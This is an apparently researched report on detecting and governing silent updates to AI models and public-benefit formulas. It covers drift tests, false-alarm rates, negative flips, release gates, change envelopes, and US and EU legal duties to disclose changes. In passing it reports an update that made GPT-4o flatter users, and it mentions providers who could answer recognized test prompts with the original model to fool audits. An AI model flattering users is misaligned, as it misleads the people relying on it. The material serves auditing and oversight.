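Other tests deliberately ignore some changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test for services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The test flagged 78 percent of substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes, which is good for that purpose. But the paper treats changes in reasoning effort, like those in temperature, as honest adjustments, although the test flagged 61 percent of switches between minimal and high effort. Lower effort was one of the changes that made Claude Code worse, so a tester looking for harmful updates would want to know about it.

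A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and answer them with the original model. Providers can also block tests without meaning to deceive. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had started requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. Some contracts forbid benchmarking altogether.

Hardware could provide better evidence, because some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which software and weights they loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced output by less than 3 percent when the server handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to agree to use this feature, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

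### False alarms in repeated tests

A 5 percent false alarm rate is tolerable for one test. If someone repeats the test every day on an unchanged model, and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 51 percent after two weeks and 79 percent after a month. The tester should expect about 18 false alarms in a year.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often a common method of monitoring AI systems raises false alarms. The method repeats a test at the 5 percent significance level each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

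One remedy is a much stricter threshold. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the distance exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of its usual variation). With a threshold this strict, the monitor may miss small changes.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a test designed for continuous checking. The software starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each new batch, bets on how the two versions' answers will differ. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The tester reports a change only if the software reaches $20, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however often the tester checks.

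They tried this on models whose safety training they had partly undone, using a separate program to score each answer's toxicity. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time. This takes far more text than a border input, but the result is easier to interpret because it concerns a particular behavior. The tester can also set a tolerance so a small rise in toxicity doesn't count.

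Many companies have one AI model grade another's answers, and an update to the grader can make an unchanged product appear worse. Li therefore has the grader repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If those scores change, the grader must have changed. In 60 trials with a real switch to another version of the grader, this check identified the cause every time.

### A change is not necessarily harmful

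The tests most sensitive to a model change often reveal the least about whether it is harmful, because fixing a bug changes token probabilities just as introducing one does. Usama and Qadir (2026) note in *Where Did the Update Go?* that a test of whether two models are equal will reject every useful update.

A larger distance doesn't reliably mean more harm either. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that their distance accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between models. Some of the largest distances were between models that both failed almost every problem but gave different wrong answers.

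An update can also harm some users even when average accuracy rises. Usama and Qadir trained a model on medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4 percent went from wrong to right and 3.3 percent from right to wrong. A user who relied on the answers that became wrong would have been worse off.

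Counting such switches is harder in ordinary conversation. When Usama and Qadir processed an unchanged model's requests in different batches, 11 to 21 percent of its chat answers changed in substance. A tester therefore has to know how often the old version would also have given a bad answer before blaming an update for one.

An inexpensive test is therefore most useful for dating a change. Someone monitoring GPT-4o in April 2025 might have noticed the change within hours of the rollout, but would have needed a separate test for flattery to identify the problem. Anyone with both versions can also compare them case by case.

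### Why a benefit recipient can't run the test

A Medicaid recipient typically gets one assessment and one result a year, and can't run the state's software on hundreds of invented questionnaires. With one old result and one new one, the shuffling test always gives a p-value of 100 percent, because swapping the labels leaves the distance unchanged. With 19 earlier results and one new one, there are 20 ways to choose which result counts as new, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5 percent. The recipient would need 19 years of earlier results to reach that level, even if their health stayed the same.

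If a formula has no randomness, one pair of identical questionnaires with different results is enough to prove that it changed. But the recipient needs the complete answers from both years, and in a questionnaire with more than 250 questions, some answers will probably have changed. It is then hard to separate the effect of the new answers from the effect of a new formula.

Pooling records from many people makes a change much easier to detect. Legal Aid of Arkansas did this informally through the phone calls it received. A systematic version would collect each person's answers, result and assessment date, then look for people with matching answers who got different results before and after some date. If it is known which answers the formula uses, people need to match only on those.

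Pooled records could reveal even more about a formula that adds up dollar amounts, as Idaho's did. With at least as many cases as unknown dollar amounts, and enough variety in the answers, an analyst could calculate the weights by solving a set of equations. Doing this separately for the years before and after July 2011 would have shown the lower constant and a weight of zero for mobility. Reconstructing Arkansas's flowchart would have taken far more records, although a single well-matched pair could still have exposed a change.

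Like Legal Aid's callers, the people who send in their records will mostly be those who lost something. Their records can prove that a formula changed, but not how many people the change harmed. Matching also can't detect a change in how assessors score people, because that changes the answers themselves.

The records should include diagnoses as well. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all groups never detected a mild decline confined to one group, while a monitor that tracked each group separately did. An average for Arkansas's whole program could similarly have hidden the cerebral palsy fault. But checking many groups again raises the risk of false alarms. An analyst who compares average hours for 20 diagnoses at the 5 percent threshold should expect one false alarm. Keeping the overall rate near 5 percent would require a threshold of 0.25 percent for each diagnosis.

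The state agency already has everyone's records, but legal aid offices have only their own clients' files and would need permission to combine them with other people's medical details.

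## Testing an update before release

The following example is invented. A state with 1,000 home care recipients plans to replace its allocation formula. Its staff run the old and new versions on everyone's latest questionnaire and get these results:

| Recipients | Weekly hours, old formula | Weekly hours, new formula | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| 300 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| 100 | 56 | 32 | −24 |

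The mean rises from 26.6 to 26.9 hours a week and 90 percent of people gain, so an official who saw only those two figures would probably approve the change. But one person in ten loses 43 percent of their care, the same drop from 56 hours to 32 that Tammy Dobbs faced in Arkansas. Together these 100 people lose 2,400 hours a week, as many as the 600 people in the first row gain.

### Measuring losses person by person

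The mean hides the harm because gains cancel losses. The tester can avoid this by calculating each person's loss:

loss = (old hours − new hours) / old hours

and then the share of people who lose more than some amount t:

share losing more than t = people with a loss above t / all people

When t is 20 percent, the share in the example is 10 percent. Losses in a real program would vary more, so the tester should report the share for several values of t. Arkansas never released figures like these.

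The tester should also break the results down by level of need and by diagnosis. Grouping people by their old hours reveals the problem in the example. Grouping them by diagnosis may not, because a group's average can hide losses just as the overall mean does. If a diagnosis covered 40 of the people who lose 24 hours and 240 of those who gain four, its average change would be zero. Counting the large losses within each diagnosis would still find the 40.

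A comparison of two versions has to count everyone, including people for whom the new version produces no usable result. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a video model judge which clip in each of 506 pairs was physically possible, under four settings. When they changed how their test software scored the clips, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.1 percent, but the number of pairs the model got right fell from 228 to 226. The accuracy figure left out ties between the four settings, and the new scoring produced more ties. The results for 214 pairs changed even though the model stayed the same. Testers therefore have to use the same test software and the same list of people for both versions.

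### How large a sample has to be

A benefits agency can run a formula on every questionnaire it holds, so it doesn't need a sample. Sampling is necessary when a person has to examine each result, as when a nurse rereads a case file or an expert grades a chatbot's answer.

Small samples are poor at finding rare harm. Suppose an update harms 1 percent of people. The chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is

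0.99ⁿ

For a sample of 30 this comes to 74 percent, so a reviewer who checked 30 files and found nothing wrong would have learned very little. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmed person, the sample has to be large enough that 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If an update harms 1 percent of people, a reviewer needs to check 299 randomly chosen files to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad result. If it harms one person in 1,000, the number rises to 2,995. Even then, the reviewer may see only one bad result and take it for an oddity. To have the same chance of seeing at least five when the update harms 1 percent of people, the reviewer would need more than 900 files.

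A reviewer who knows which group to check needs far fewer files. If an update harms half the people with a particular diagnosis, five random files from that group have a 97 percent chance of including at least one person who was harmed. Very widespread harm is also easy to find, which is why a sample was enough to expose the harm in Missouri's first draft.

### When a new version breaks what worked

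AI researchers have studied updates that improve average performance but make some cases worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make worse decisions about them.

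The researchers tested the idea with a game. Workers recruited online could accept an AI's advice, which was right 80 percent of the time, or work out the answer themselves. Accepting good advice earned four cents, accepting bad advice cost sixteen, and working out the answer earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. When the more accurate version made new kinds of mistakes, the workers did worse than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

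Bansal and his co-authors measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term negative flip for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

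An update that raises accuracy from 90 to 92 percent could have corrected 2 percent of cases and made none worse, or corrected 6 percent and turned 4 percent from right to wrong. The negative flip rate, which is the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, is zero in the first scenario and 4 percent in the second. The compatibility score, which is the share of previously correct cases that remain correct, is 86/90 in the second scenario, or about 96 percent.

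Flips occur even when a developer isn't trying to change anything. Yan and his co-authors compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3 percent, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If the differences split evenly between gains and losses, replacing one with the other would produce 5.2 percent negative flips and no net improvement.

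Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, during training. In one experiment, researchers penalized a new classifier for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.3 to 30.5 percent.

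### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that blocks an update unless its test results meet limits set in advance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose gates for companies that build products on another company's model. The company writes down what its product requires, groups its tests by type of risk, and checks each group separately, so that good results in one group can't make up for bad results in another. For a coding assistant, it might require a 95 percent pass rate on database tests, the correct format in every output, and no security violations.

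They tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for passwords and databases was mostly stable across models, but results on tasks that required a strict data format got worse in several ways, with some models returning empty files or adding text the prompt had ruled out. One database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they take as a sign of a silent update. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

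Such a gate guarantees only that the model passed these particular tests. Chishti and his co-authors acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to show that a set of prompts covers enough. A model that fails one test in ten would still pass 25 tests in a row about 7 percent of the time. The gate also works only if the company can keep using the old model while it tests the new one. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, the company can discover any damage only afterward.

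A gate can also put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules for approving an update. Let D be the measured change in a group's average score, m the margin of error, and ε the largest acceptable drop:

no harm detected: D + m ≥ −ε

safety shown: D − m ≥ −ε

Under the "no harm detected" rule, the developer releases an update unless the data clearly show harm. A smaller test has a larger margin of error, so an update passes more easily when the developer tests less. Under the "safety shown" rule, the developer keeps the old version unless the data rule out an unacceptable drop.

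Zhang and his co-authors simulated an update that affected 32 groups, with 512 test cases in each, and lowered one group's score too far. The update passed a "no harm detected" test in 99.7 percent of trials, but passed a "safety shown" test, which requires evidence of safety, in only 2.6 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the score dropped by 0.022, barely over the acceptable limit of 0.02. But when the drop is four times the limit, the update still passes the "no harm detected" test 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for "safety shown".

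The stricter rule doesn't need a tougher threshold when there are more groups, because a harmful update can be released only if it passes in the group it harms. However, the rule blocks many good updates when groups are small. In an experiment on handwritten digits with 35 to 37 test images per digit, every proposed update failed, including those from training that had raised average accuracy.

The test also stops working if developers keep trying candidate updates until one passes. When the researchers tested 100 slightly harmful candidates and released any that passed, at least one got through in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates lowered this to 3 percent. An agency that keeps revising a draft formula on the same sample of questionnaires has a similar problem, and should check the final draft on questionnaires it hasn't used before.

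An agency that runs its formula on every current recipient knows each of their results exactly, with no margin of error, so it can protect even a group of five.

### Testing without a correct answer

Often nobody knows the right answer, but people can agree on how a change in the facts should affect it. Adding an extra space to a movie review shouldn't change whether a model classifies it as positive, and adding "not" in the right place should reverse the result. Programmers call this metamorphic testing.

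Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) present Alteron, a tool that runs such tests on successive versions of a text classifier. They started with one model and updated it three times: retraining it, compressing it into a smaller model, and storing its weights less precisely. They applied ten kinds of edits to texts from several standard collections, which gave 81 comparisons between versions. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under their rules.

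In one comparison, retraining raised accuracy from 46 to 73 percent on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But among 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after the tool added spaces fell from 69 percent with the old version to 45 percent with the new one.

Alteron leaves out examples that only one version gets right, so it can't detect negative flips, and a developer would need to count those separately. Its results also depend on the edits preserving or reversing the meaning as intended. The classifiers in this study were an older and much simpler type than current chatbots, so the number of regressions found doesn't predict how often chatbot updates will cause regressions.

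The method suits care formulas. A tester could take each questionnaire, raise one answer from "limited assistance" to "extensive assistance", and list everyone whose hours fall. In Arkansas, people disputed whether catching pneumonia lowered a person's hours. Anyone with the software could have settled the dispute by adding pneumonia to every questionnaire and rerunning the formula. The same test with cerebral palsy might have exposed the vendor's coding error before anyone lost care.

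### Declaring what an update should change

Most useful updates are supposed to change some results, so a tester needs to separate intended changes from side effects. Usama and Qadir propose that developers declare a "change envelope", the set of cases that an update should affect, before they train the new version. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, so nobody can quietly redraw the envelope later to fit the results. The tester then measures leakage:

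leakage = changed decisions outside the envelope / all decisions outside the envelope

One of the tested updates taught a model to classify science and technology news as business. It worked on 83 percent of those articles, but about 90 percent of the decisions it changed had nothing to do with classifying news. In the training questions, science was always option D and business always option C, so the model had partly learned to prefer C to D. Shuffling the options reduced leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent in one model. Across this update and others meant to improve medical or legal answers, about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the envelope.

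The best remedy found was to train the new version to match the old one's answers on many ordinary questions while it learned the new task. This reduced leakage from the news update to 1.6 percent. For many updates trained this way, a few hundred to a few thousand cases were enough to certify that leakage was below 5 percent. Nobody had to know the correct answers, because the test only checks whether the two versions agree.

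The certificate depends on the test cases resembling those in actual use, and it applies to short, definite decisions rather than open conversation. It doesn't show that changes inside the envelope are improvements. The average can also hide a badly affected group. One update changed only 5.3 percent of decisions outside its envelope but about 90 percent of those on one set of closely related questions. Usama and Qadir warn that people may take "certified" to mean "safe".

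The check is much simpler for a benefits formula. If a state says it is changing only the weight on living alone, it can run the new formula on everyone who doesn't live alone and expect no differences. Arkansas sent participants a letter promising the same services. If it had treated that letter as a declaration, every change in hours the following year would have counted as leakage.

### Checking only the cases that differ

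Finding out whether the new version's answers are right can be expensive, since a person may have to establish the correct answer for each case, which researchers call labeling it. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, describes a method called DISCERN that avoids most of this work. If two versions give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in their accuracy. It follows that

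drop in accuracy ≤ share of cases where the versions disagree

If the old and new versions disagree on 0.5 percent of cases, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points, and nobody needs to label any cases to establish this limit. DISCERN first estimates the rate of disagreement from unlabeled cases. If that rate isn't low enough to approve the update, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The statistical method remains valid when results are checked continuously, so the developer can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

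Balachandran replayed thousands of such audits, mostly on small classifiers, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56 percent needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1 percent of cases, a typical audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled every case. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 audits of updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, and in none of the 2,406 audits of updates that did not lower it.

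The guarantee holds only if people choose which cases to label without knowing how each case turned out, so a company that labels only the cases users complain about loses the guarantee. The method also assumes that a correct answer exists and that the cases don't change much during the audit.

DISCERN limits the average drop, which may not protect the people most at risk. In a program the size of Arkansas's, with 8,800 participants, a one-point tolerance permits nearly 88 more wrong decisions, all of which could affect people with the same diagnosis. DISCERN can give separate verdicts for groups, but only for groups the tester has defined.

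In the invented example, everyone's hours change, so checking only the differences would save no work. The method is more useful for an eligibility test, where most people get the same result under both versions. Reviewers could then spend their time on the people who would lose eligibility.

### Parallel running, staged release and rollback

Tests on old cases can't show how a new version will handle future ones. To find out, an agency can run both versions on new cases but act only on the old version's results. Programmers call this shadow testing. In a care program, an assessor would visit as usual and the person would receive the hours set by the old formula, while the agency recorded what the new formula would have given.

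Nobody loses care during such a trial, but it can't show how people will respond once the new results count. Assessors in Missouri may have scored people more generously after the state raised its threshold, but they would have had no reason to do so during a trial in which the new scores had no effect. With a chatbot, the user never sees the shadow version's answer, so the test can't show how the conversation would have continued.

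In a staged release, the new version takes effect for a small share of people first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. This reveals how people respond, but it exposes some of them to harm. If the invented state started with 10 random recipients, there would be about a 35 percent chance of including none of the 100 who lose heavily. A two-week stage would also be too short to show whether people end up in nursing homes.

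A staged release helps only if the developer measures the right things. OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users but missed the problem, partly because it relied on their ratings. Arkansas had something like a staged release by accident, because people moved to the new formula only as nurses reassessed them. But the department carried on even after it counted, in May 2016, how many people had lost hours.

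Rollback limits the damage if the developer keeps the old version working and decides in advance what result will trigger a return to it. This is harder for a benefits agency that has also replaced its questionnaire, because the old formula needs answers to the old questions, and the agency would have to keep asking them for a while. Rollback also can't make up for the baths and meals people have already missed.

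An agency can make rollback less necessary by letting anyone whose hours would fall sharply keep their old hours until someone reviews their case. In the invented example, this means at most 100 reviews, and the other 900 people can get their increases right away.

### What a test can't decide

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that traditional software testing depends on well-defined correct outputs, which AI systems often lack. Care formulas lack them too, as Osman, Paul and Weil found when one person's answers led to different decisions in different states. Testers usually compare the update's results with the old version's instead. This treats the old version as correct, so an update that repeats all its mistakes will pass.

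A test that counts losses can block a correction. When the American transplant network restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the race term in the kidney function formula, they moved ahead of others on the list, while the number of kidneys stayed the same. A test that rejected any update that moved someone down the list would have kept the unfair order.

The limits are value judgments that no statistical method can settle. A test with a 10 percent threshold for serious loss would not have flagged M.R. in Washington State, although the Ninth Circuit found that her 8.9 percent cut created a serious risk of institutionalization. The court that ordered Idaho to test its formula regularly left the two sides to agree on a plan, and nine years later they still hadn't.

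Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest adding up the benefits and costs of running an AI system but leaving out severe harms that have no reasonable price, such as a serious medical error. They set a maximum probability for those harms, and a system that exceeds it is unacceptable however large its benefits. Under this approach, four extra hours for each of 600 people in the invented example would not make up for a 24-hour cut to each of 100. Someone still has to decide which harms are severe and how much risk of them to accept.

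The test also can't show whether the cut is justified. Perhaps the old formula gave those 100 people more than they needed while the other 900 went short. But officials can use the test to compare alternatives that use the same total hours. If the state limited everyone's loss to 10 percent, the 100 people would keep 50.4 hours a week instead of falling to 32. The state could find the 1,840 hours this would take by raising the 600 people from 20 hours to about 21 rather than 24. To choose between the plans, officials would need to know what people in both groups go without at each level of care. Nurses could visit all of the 100 to find out before the formula changes.

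## Legal duties to declare a change

A state that ran tests like these would know, before its new formula took effect, which people stood to lose care. Under Medicaid rules, whether it would have to tell them depends on what the change does to their benefits. Under the rules for federal agencies, medical devices and AI in the European Union, the duty to declare a change depends mainly on what has changed in the system.

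| Rules | Which changes count | Who must be told | When | What follows if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Any cut to a person's benefits or eligibility | That person | Usually at least 10 days before | The state may have to restore services and make back payments |
| AI used by US federal agencies | Those that make earlier tests or documents misleading | Mainly officials inside the agency | No deadline for telling the public | The agency must stop using AI that breaks the rules |
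| US medical devices | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The regulator, then users | Before release, or in a plan approved earlier | Selling the changed device is illegal |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and new purposes | Mainly regulators, through the system's records | Before the changed system enters service | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

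### Notice before a Medicaid cut

eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations, requires a state to write to a recipient at least 10 days before it takes an "action", which includes ending, suspending or reducing benefits. The rule covers a cut in hours whatever the cause, including a new answer on the questionnaire, a new weight in the formula or a coding mistake. But a state can rewrite its whole formula without sending this notice to anyone whose benefits stay the same or rise.

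The notice must give the specific reasons for the cut and either the regulation that supports it or the change in law that requires it. It must also explain how to request a hearing and when services continue while the hearing is pending. People who request a hearing before the cut takes effect normally keep their services until the decision, though the state may recover the cost if they lose. If they win, the state must make corrective payments back to the date of the mistake.

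A state can give less warning in some situations, for example when it has evidence of probable fraud or a doctor has prescribed a different level of care. Software updates and budget shortages are not among the exceptions.

Before the hearing, the recipient may examine the case file and every document the agency plans to use. This helps if the assessor wrote down a wrong answer, but it may not help if the formula is faulty, because an agency that relies only on the final score could leave the software out of both the file and the hearing documents.

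### When a state can refuse a hearing

A state doesn't have to hold a hearing when "the sole issue is a Federal or State law requiring an automatic change" that hurts some or all recipients. This is sensible in a simple case, such as a legislature ending dental coverage for all adults, because a hearing officer can't restore the coverage.

Formula updates can appear to fall under the exception. When a state lowers the hours for a whole tier by regulation, everyone in the tier loses the same amount, and officials can argue that there are no individual circumstances to discuss. Washington State told recipients in 2010 that they could not appeal a cut of this kind. If the exception applies, people lose the hearing and, with it, the usual way to keep their services while they dispute the cut.

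The exception removes only the hearing, and the state must still send a notice that identifies the change in law. It also applies only if the law is the sole issue. Someone who says that the software put them in the wrong tier is disputing a fact. Similarly, the law did not require the error Arkansas made in calculating hours for people with cerebral palsy. But recipients can't raise such a fault unless they suspect it. If the state tells them only that hours have changed for everyone, a complaint will sound like an objection to the law, and the state can more easily refuse to hear it.

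There also has to be a law, and a setting in a vendor's software or an instruction in an agency's manual isn't obviously one. A separate rule about keeping services during an appeal refers more broadly to "law or policy". A person whose hours fell because of an internal policy should therefore still get a hearing, but may lose the services before the decision if policy turns out to be the only issue.

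### Two Pennsylvania rules that were not regulations

In February 2026, a Pennsylvania court considered when an agency's rule has the force of law. The case concerned whether the state had properly adopted two limits on paid care. The limits were easy to understand, and the case did not involve an algorithm.

Bret Dunkelberger, who is 32 and has severe autism, was approved for about 98 hours of care a week. His mother, a registered nurse, provided it through a company in which she was the only full-time employee. In October 2019 a county official emailed her that one relative could be paid for at most 40 hours a week, and all relatives together for at most 60. The official wrote that this limit "must be followed to the letter". Another rule limited paid care during out-of-state travel to 30 days a year.

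Both limits were in a state manual and in Pennsylvania's waiver agreement with the federal government, but not in the published code of regulations. When Dunkelberger appealed, the hearing officer treated them as regulations and said he had no authority to decide whether they were valid. *Bret Dunkelberger v. Department of Human Services* (Leavitt, 2026) reversed the decision. By then even the department agreed that the hearing officer had been wrong on both points.

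To decide whether the limits were "binding norms", the judges looked at whether the wording was mandatory, how the department applied the limits, and whether officials had discretion to depart from them. In Pennsylvania an agency can't create a binding norm without giving public notice, taking comments, and submitting the rule for legal and legislative review. The department replied that it was only interpreting existing law, but it couldn't name the statute or regulation it was interpreting. The court declared both limits void.

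A formula that fixes people's hours and gives nurses no power to change them would fit this test at least as well. A Pennsylvania agency would have a harder time defending such a formula if it appeared only in a manual or a vendor's code. The state also could not easily rely on the exception for automatic changes in law if the supposed law turned out to be void. In May the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania granted Dunkelberger's request to publish the opinion as a reported decision, over the department's objection. The ruling doesn't settle the question for other states, which have their own rulemaking laws, as the Arkansas case showed.

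Personal notice can't replace this public procedure. In a companion case described by the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2026), the Errickson family received a 10-day notice that the two limits would apply to their benefits, but that notice did not give the public a chance to comment on the rules.

The victory was slow and may not last. Dunkelberger appealed in October 2019 and received notice of a hearing in March 2024, although federal rules normally require a final decision within 90 days. The department argued that the delay did no harm because it had suspended the limit on relatives' hours during the pandemic and until November 2023. The court did not decide whether the hearing was late, because Dunkelberger had not raised the issue earlier.

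After the ruling, the state put similar limits into agreements and consent forms. The Express' *Shapiro admin rules for Medicaid recipients spark lawsuit from people with disabilities* (2026) reports that people had until August 6 to sign or face possible "involuntary termination" from their services. Four people filed a class action in September. The state says the court objected to its procedure, not to the limits themselves. Sahhar (2026) reports that the state also plans to amend its regulations to give itself formal authority to set the limits.

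### Rules for AI in federal agencies

A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were doing so.

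An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its likely effects in writing. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency can't see the code or the model, it can run a black-box test or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. After release, the agency's monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, which matters because a vendor may change the model without the agency knowing. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

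The memorandum also defines a "significant modification", which calls for a new assessment. An update is significant if it changes the AI's effects enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. This definition is more useful than the word "material" alone because a reviewer can check whether the old document is still true. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flattering would probably have met the test, as would Idaho's removal of mobility from its formula.

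However, the memorandum doesn't require agencies to tell the public about such a modification. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risks or seriously obstruct the agency's work, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. Members of the public can't enforce this, because the memorandum gives them no rights.

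The memorandum also does not cover benefits run by the states, because it applies only to AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf. It presumes that AI is high-impact when the AI allocates care under public insurance or determines whether someone can keep a benefit. That describes the Arkansas and Idaho formulas almost exactly, but they fall outside the memorandum because states run their own Medicaid programs. The memorandum could cover AI in a federally run benefit such as Social Security.

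Even a federal agency would not have to follow these rules for a care formula written entirely by people, because the memorandum excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". That exclusion would probably cover a flowchart like the one in Arkansas. Idaho's formula would be more likely to count as AI, because software calculated its weights from past records and under the memorandum no system is too simple to qualify.

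Agencies also have some freedom to decide which uses are high-impact. Screening job applicants is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. This may be right, because an AI tool can influence a decision without being its principal basis, but it is also an easy argument for an agency to make about its own software.

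A new contract clause could help agencies find out what their vendors have changed. Venable (2026), a law firm, described a June draft by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, that would have required sellers of language models to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final version took effect on October 19. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final version combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the right to run tests. Zava recommends the same terms to private buyers. An agency that gets the notice and the new model can run a regression test before it switches.

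### Approving future changes to medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. A manufacturer usually needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is poorly suited to AI that the manufacturer expects to retrain many times, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

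The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker must set pass marks for the tests before it knows how the new version performs.

One example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when they suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms. The maker's plan allows this only if the software remains at least as good at detecting real emergencies.

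Suppose the approved version detects 90 of 100 emergencies and sounds 40 false alarms on the same test records. A retrained version that detects 90 and sounds 25 false alarms passes, and the maker can release it without another review. A version that detects 85 and sounds 10 false alarms fails, even though nurses might prefer it.

The maker might also discover that the retrained software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. Even though the new function could save lives, the maker can't advertise and release it without a new FDA review, because the plan covered only reducing false alarms. Releasing a change without a required review makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for products that a company may not sell.

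The guidance also recommends that makers tell users in the labeling that a device has a plan, and that they update the labeling when they make a change. A hospital can then connect a new pattern of alarms with a new version.

The plan resembles Usama and Qadir's change envelope, except that a regulator approves the limits. How well it protects people depends on those limits. For example, the alarm's plan would need a separate pass mark for children to catch a version that missed more of their emergencies. The plan works best when the maker can foresee the change. Anthropic could not have listed the compiler bug in a plan, but a plan could have required tests after any new code reached the servers.

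### Modified AI systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act similarly defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

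Abraham and Bucknall's complaint about vague wording is therefore only partly fair to the Act. The problem is that the definition depends on whether the system still complies, not on how many people got a worse result, and the provider usually judges compliance itself.

The Act covers benefits much more directly than the American memorandum. It classifies as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties. The provider must keep a record of relevant changes over the system's life, but this record is for regulators, not the public.

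The people affected must be told that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that seriously harms them. Neither right includes notice of an update. Someone whose benefits fell could learn what part the AI played in the decision without learning that the system had changed since last year.

Simple formulas may also fall outside these rules. The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some long-established ways of fitting a formula to data. Idaho's formula might therefore count as AI for a US federal agency but not for a European one.

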